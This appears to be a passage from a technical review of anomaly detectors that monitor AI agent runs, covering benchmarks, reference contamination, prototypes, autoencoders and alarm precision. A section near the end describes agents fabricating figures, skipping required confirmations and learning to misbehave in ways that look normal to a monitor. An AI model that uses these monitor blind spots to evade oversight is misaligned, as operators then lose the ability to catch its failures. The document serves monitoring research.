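The agents in the escape rooms at least made their errors unprompted. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also labels runs automatically, but does so by altering one step of a good run and having a language model write the rest. This produced 31,742 faulty runs across 13 kinds of task, a much wider range than the escape rooms. But a detector trained on them may learn to recognise the alterations, a problem that Trajectory Guard's synthetic failures also have.

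### Whether a wrong answer is unusual behaviour

Errors can be part of a model's normal behaviour. GPT-4.1, for example, got 58% of its updates wrong. One-class training can exclude these errors only if every action is labelled. The escape rooms provide such labels automatically, but most real applications don't.

Some of the labelled errors involve no misbehaviour. If one agent solves the clue wrongly and the next adds the wrong number correctly, *MAADBench* marks both actions as wrong, even though the second agent did its job. A detector that gives the second action a low anomaly score is right about the behaviour but loses points in the evaluation. Inherited errors like this and mistakes in reasoning are the two most common kinds of error in the benchmark.

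An agent can also reach the right result while behaving badly. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 31,264 agent runs on tool-use tasks and judged the process separately from the result. Of the runs that passed the task's check, 9.3% still contained an anomaly, such as ignoring an error or writing to an outside system before resolving an ambiguity. A benchmark that labels only wrong answers as anomalies would count a detector's alarms on these runs as false, although an operator might well want them.

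Labels helped with this target too. Language models without task-specific training flagged 42% to 50% of the runs, though only 14.8% were anomalous. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained on labelled runs flagged 18% and caught 81% of the anomalies. Its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4 without such training. The trained model kept its advantage on runs from an agent model missing from its training data, though the tasks came from the same collection.

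## What the detectors assume about normal execution

All these detectors rely on the assumption that distance from normal behaviour correlates with failure. Whether it does depends on which runs count as normal, how the model represents them and what the agent's failures look like. The table compares the main detectors on these points and lists where their builders used labels.

| System | Unit scored | Reference for normality | Source of "normal" data | Where labels entered |
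|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumiMAS | run | rebuilt version of the logs | about 2,000 benign runs per application | threshold |
| Trajectory Guard | plan | rebuilt steps, match with the task | published plans taken to be good | threshold |
| MASC | step | predicted next step, one prototype | a fifth of Who&When, which holds only failed runs | unclear: perhaps choice of steps and settings |
| BlindGuard | agent | the other agents in the run | attack-free runs | number of attackers, noise level |
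| XG-Guard | agent | average theme of the conversation | attack-free runs | number of attackers, settings for each attack |
| OAT | step of a failed run | path rebuilt from the run itself | 103 runs that met every required claim | run outcomes, perhaps choice of layer |
| SILENT-Bench detector | run | average activation | 64 runs with the correct final database | run outcomes, perhaps choice of layer |
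| FAIL-Detect | moment in a robot's run | successful runs, with a limit for each time step | successful runs | run outcomes, choice of inputs |
| Dubey's monitor | step, with a running total | predicted next step | healthy runs of the same agent | run outcomes, weights of the combined version |

Every row has an entry in the last column, but some entries take much more work than others. Checking whether a run succeeded is often easy, while setting a threshold on labelled failures requires collecting failures first.

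Researchers disagree about which of these systems count as label-free. Advani trained Trajectory Guard's network on good plans but set its threshold with labelled failures. It is therefore not quite right to describe it as working without anomaly labels, as Dubey does, or to list it among supervised detectors that need many failed runs for training, as Naagarajan and Streif do.

Naagarajan and Streif prove that every fitted quantity in their detector depends only on trusted runs. But the detector uses the model's last layer, which had the highest AUROC in a sweep across layers, and computing AUROC requires labelled failures. They also conclude that going without labels does not reduce performance, because a classifier trained on labelled activations had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.842 for activation distance on the same 165 runs. That comparison is unfair to the classifier, which they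 always tested on runs it had not trained on. When each trusted run is likewise left out of its own reference, activation distance has an AUROC of 0.781, about equal to the classifier's.

### Sound training runs

Builders usually keep the runs that reached the right result, but an agent can make mistakes and still reach it. In the escape rooms in *MAADBench*, between 7.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 30.4% (DeepSeek-R1) of all wrong actions occurred in puzzles that the agents solved.

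If a builder trained a detector on every action from solved puzzles, roughly 1% of those actions would be errors for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15% for DeepSeek-R1. These estimates are based on the published success rates and assume that solved and failed puzzles contain about the same number of actions. Most of DeepSeek-R1's errors in solved puzzles appear to be formatting errors, such as invalid JSON, which a simple check could remove.

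Planning errors are harder to filter out. All of them occurred in puzzles that the agents solved, because a bad choice causes problems only in later puzzles, so filtering by puzzle would keep every one. Filtering by whole room would at least remove the choices that made a room unsolvable, so checking the outcome of the entire task is safer than checking the outcomes of its parts.

How much these errors matter depends on the reference. In Naagarajan and Streif's test with failed runs mixed into the 21 successes of their earlier set, the AUROC of text distance fell steadily while that of activation distance held:

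| Failed runs added | Share of the reference | Activation distance | Text distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 8.7% | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 19.2% | 0.848 | 0.816 |
| 9 | 30% | 0.849 | 0.753 |

An average of reference runs can tolerate a fair amount of contamination by failures. If failures lie at a distance D from good runs and make up a share q of the reference, the average is qD from the good runs and (1 − q)D from the failures. With q = 0.3, those distances are 0.3D and 0.7D, so failures still score higher. The order flips only when failures are the majority. Real runs are spread out and overlap, which is why text distance gets worse well before that point.

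Contamination also raises the detection threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure. Suppose a detector scores every failure above every good run, and its builder sets the threshold at the 90% quantile of the reference scores. If 30% of the reference runs are unnoticed failures, the threshold falls among the failures' scores, and the detector catches only one failure in three despite a perfect AUROC. With 5% contamination, the threshold still falls among the good runs' scores, and the detector catches every failure.

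Unnoticed failures in the training runs affect flexible models more than averages, because a flexible model can learn a recurring failure as one more normal pattern. The unsupervised methods in *ADBench* did worse when the same anomalies occurred repeatedly. A common remedy is to fit the model, drop the few per cent of training runs with the highest anomaly scores and fit it again. This removes unnoticed failures, but it also removes good runs that took a rare route.

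### One centre or several

A detector with a single prototype assumes that the embeddings of normal runs cluster around one point. Suppose an agent can find a customer's order by order number or by email address, and that these two routes have embeddings at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If both are equally common, the prototype is their average, (0, 0), and every good run has a squared distance of 1 from it. A failed run at (0, 0), perhaps one that mixes the two routes and finishes neither, has a distance of 0, which is the best possible score.

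Mahalanobis distance does not help, because a point at the mean scores zero whatever the covariance. Mittag and colleagues note that it assumes a roughly elliptical cloud of normal data. They also note that density estimates, which can represent two separate clouds, get worse as the number of dimensions grows. This is a serious drawback for embeddings with 384 dimensions.

The simplest remedy is to keep several prototypes c₁, …, c_K and measure the distance to the nearest:

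s(x) = minₖ ‖x − cₖ‖²

With prototypes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both good routes score 0 and the failure scores 1. But the builder has to choose K, the number of prototypes, and a large K makes contamination worse. Suppose the reference set has 96 good runs and four failures of the same kind. The failures pull a single average only 4% of the way towards them. A clustering method with an extra centre may place it on the failures, and future failures of that kind will then score close to zero.

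A monitor with several prototypes also can't detect a good run of the wrong task. Suppose now that (1, 0) stands for refunds and (−1, 0) for bookings. If the customer asks for a refund and the agent makes a booking, the run lands exactly on the bookings prototype and scores 0. Conditioning on the task means comparing the run with the refunds prototype, which gives a score of 4. A task with two good routes still needs a prototype for each.

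Using separate references requires normal runs for each task or group of tasks. For activation distance, a few runs may be enough. When Naagarajan and Streif built separate references from 3 to 16 successful airline runs, the AUROC within the airline domain stayed between 0.81 and 0.82. With two to five retail runs, it was between 0.71 and 0.72 in the retail domain. Separate references for each domain may not be necessary, because on the 660-run set a reference from one domain worked almost as well in the other. But in the same paper they also warn that references do not transfer cleanly between domains. Both domains are customer service, so these results provide little evidence about an agent that both writes code and books travel.

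A monitor can also use earlier steps in the run as context. In a preliminary test for MASC, Shen and colleagues used a simple nearest-neighbour method to add this context to each step's embedding. The distance among normal steps fell from 1.45 to 1.10, but the gap between normal and faulty steps grew only modestly. Grouping normal steps more tightly is therefore not enough by itself to separate them from faulty steps, because the same context can move the faulty steps closer too.

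OAT goes furthest in this direction because the observed run steers the path that OAT rebuilds. It can follow either of two good routes, but it may also follow a bad one. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* suggests that future work replace the distance with the negative log-probability of each step under a learned distribution. This distribution could give both routes a high probability and the gap between them a low one. In the surgical-robot study, a probability score performed much better than prediction error, but nobody has tested this version of OAT.

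### Autoencoders that rebuild anomalies too

Reconstruction error is useful only if the autoencoder reconstructs normal runs well and other runs badly. Training enforces only the first condition. The second is an assumption, because the loss contains no term for inputs outside the training data.

A small linear example shows how the hope can fail. Suppose normal runs last between one and two minutes and use a thousand tokens per minute, so that each run is a point (t, t) with t between 1 and 2. An autoencoder with one hidden unit can compress each point to t and rebuild it perfectly. Now consider three abnormal runs:

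| Run | Minutes, thousands of tokens | Rebuilt as | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many tokens for its length | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| Somewhat too long | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 0 |
| Stuck in a loop | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | 0 |

The autoencoder has learned that tokens rise with time, and the looping run fits that pattern. A linear autoencoder's error measures only the distance from the line or plane on which the normal data lies, so any point on that line or plane gets an error of zero, however far it is from the normal data. Networks with nonlinear units can do the same. For example, the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, makes a network linear within each of many regions, so the network can extend a pattern well beyond the training data.

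Mittag and colleagues give this as the main limitation of the autoencoder in their benchmark, and warn against interpreting reconstruction error as a probability that something is wrong. The weak results of autoencoders on the spacecraft faults and in *MAADBench* are consistent with this limitation, but they don't prove that the networks rebuilt the anomalies too well. Reconstruction error can also be uninformative when normal inputs are hard to rebuild. Publishing the errors for good and bad runs separately would show which problem occurred.

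One remedy is to score the compressed code as well as the reconstruction error. In the example, the looping run has a code of 50, while normal codes lie between 1 and 2, so even a crude measure of distance from the average code would catch it. LumiMAS's third autoencoder partly does this, but it also scores the codes by reconstruction error, so it can have the same weakness.

Another remedy is a memory module. During training, the network learns a fixed set of typical codes, m₁, …, m_M. For a new input, it replaces the code z with a weighted average of the stored ones before rebuilding:

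ẑ = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ, with wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

Stored codes that are more similar to z get larger weights. ẑ always stays within the range of the stored codes. If these lie between 1 and 2, the looping run is reconstructed as (2, 2) at most, and its error is at least 2 × 48² = 4,608.

The memory has to use only one or a few stored codes per input to avoid the problem of the two routes. Otherwise, it can combine codes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal weights to get (0, 0), and the network can rebuild a failure that lies halfway between them. With exactly one code per input, the method is close to measuring the distance to the nearest prototype, and the builder again has to choose how many prototypes to store. None of the detectors in the table uses such a memory module, so its value for agents is an open question.

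### Unusual and wrong

Solomon and colleagues base LumiMAS on the explicit assumption that failures show up as abnormal execution or abnormal communication between agents. A detector that relies on this assumption can miss common mistakes and flag good solutions that are rare. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that, in OAT, an anomaly may not have caused the failure, and the step that did may look normal.

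The difference is easiest to see with probabilities. An anomaly detector gives a high score to a step that is rare among normal steps. An operator wants to know how likely the step is to be wrong. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong, and compare two kinds of step:

| Kind of step | Share of correct steps | Share of wrong steps | Chance that such a step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used tool that suits the task | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
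| Routine unit conversion | 10% | 50% | 4.8% |

A detector that flags rare steps would score the first kind much higher, although the second is almost 50 times as likely to be wrong. A more accurate model of normal behaviour would not fix this, because the detector lacks information about what failures look like.

When Yeh and colleagues labelled the runs for OAT, they counted it as normal exploration if an agent tried new keywords after a failed search. If it sent the same query again after the same unsuccessful result, they marked every repetition as an error. A detector that looks for novelty may rank the new keywords as more anomalous than the repeated query, because only the new keywords change the embedding.

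Which features work depends on how the agent tends to fail. Run length helped on the airline tasks in SILENT-Bench, but it would be nearly useless on the runs used for OAT, where successes averaged 7.2 steps and failures 7.3. Repetition is also unreliable, since Naagarajan and Streif found repeated calls or transitions in only 27% of failed runs and in 14% of trusted ones. Even when they used both text and activations, each with a nominal false positive rate of 10%, they missed 36 of 144 failures.

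Invented facts are especially hard to detect from behaviour. In one of Dubey's live runs, the agent made up a figure, and the monitor's running total stayed flat because the agent's actions, timing and wording had not changed. The evidence is thin, because Dubey's preregistered study called for at least ten such cases and the planned 55 runs produced only two. Dubey therefore made no claim about detecting them. A fixed check that every stated number can be traced to a tool result caught all 26 fabrications that Dubey later provoked.

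Dubey added features for the content of tool results, which raised detection from 14% to 90% on 58 runs with malformed tool data. The gain depended on the corruption being visible in that content. On some agent frameworks, the text of the results stayed the same and the new features did not improve detection. A separate check compared each result with the formats its tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of cases with corrupted context.

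These fixes work because someone thought about a particular failure and chose a feature that reveals it. This requires no labelled examples, but it requires knowing how the agent fails, and a detector of unknown failures is supposed to work without that knowledge.

Another way to look for mistakes is to compare an agent's answers with one another. Solomon and colleagues had each agent repeat its task three more times and flagged the original answer if it disagreed with the majority. This caught 83% of hallucinations but also flagged 46% of sound runs. The method relies on mistakes varying between attempts, so it misses any mistake the agent makes every time.

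### Agents that look normal while misbehaving

An anomaly score depends only on the features the monitor computes. If misconduct and ordinary work have the same features, they get the same score, and no threshold can separate them. If their features are similar, their scores are too, and catching the misconduct means also flagging a lot of ordinary work.

A monitor can learn bad behaviour as normal even when the agent hides nothing. Solomon and colleagues suggest that LumiMAS does poorly on biased answers because the bias comes from the model's training data, which makes biased and unbiased runs look alike. Similarly, if an agent has always skipped a required confirmation, the monitor will have learned to treat runs without it as normal. Such violations are common even in successful τ-bench runs, so a reference built from successes could easily contain many of them.

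The problem gets worse if the agent's behaviour adapts to the monitor. If a developer rewards an agent for low anomaly scores, or keeps only the versions that raise few alarms, some of the resulting agents will behave better, but others will do the same wrong things in a more typical way. The score doesn't distinguish the two. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* warns that developers could use attribution tools to make agents evade detection instead of improving them. Keeping the monitor's scores out of training and selection avoids this pressure, but an agent may still learn to look normal for other reasons, such as training that rewards answers that look right to a human reviewer.

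The attacks used to test LumiMAS and BlindGuard did not adapt to the monitor, so the tests so far are weak evidence of how detectors would handle attacks that do. Even with these unadapted attacks, the language-model agent that sorts LumiMAS's alarms often mislabelled them as hallucinations, probably because both produce answers that don't match the input.

Naagarajan and Streif point out that an operator could also misuse a working monitor by quietly dropping the flagged runs to hide failures. They recommend keeping the alarms in the audit trail so that reviewers can see if any have been removed.

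### Alarms when few runs fail

Even if the other assumptions hold reasonably well, a monitor's alarms can be mostly false because failures are rare. Let π be the share of runs that fail, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The precision is then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

LumiMAS's combined detector had an average recall of 0.768 and an average false positive rate of 0.267. If an operator used it on 10,000 runs, of which 1% failed, it would catch about 77 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag about 2,643 of the 9,900 good runs. Only about 77 of the 2,720 alarms would be correct, a precision of 0.028. Solomon and colleagues report a much higher average precision, 0.752, because half of their test runs were failures.

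The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates. The last column uses the recall of 0.68 and false positive rate of 0.10 measured after a language model checked each alarm.

| Runs that fail | Precision, detector alone | Precision, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 87% |
| 20% | 42% | 63% |
| 5% | 13% | 26% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 6.4% |

A precision of 2.8% is nearly three times better than picking runs at random, so the detector could help decide which runs to review first. But a reviewer would have to check about 35 alarms to find one failure, and the detector would miss 23 of the 100 failures.

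*MAADBench* cites studies in which multi-agent systems failed 41% to 87% of the time. At those rates, the detector's precision would be between 67% and 95%, but fixing such a system matters more than monitoring it. As an agent fails less often, a larger share of the same detector's alarms will be false.

If 1% of runs fail, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.8% at the same recall for half the alarms to be correct. That is about 1/34 of the measured rate. The existing tests are too small to establish a rate that low. Each LumiMAS test set has 100 benign runs, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have an actual false positive rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. At 3%, only about one alarm in five would be correct.
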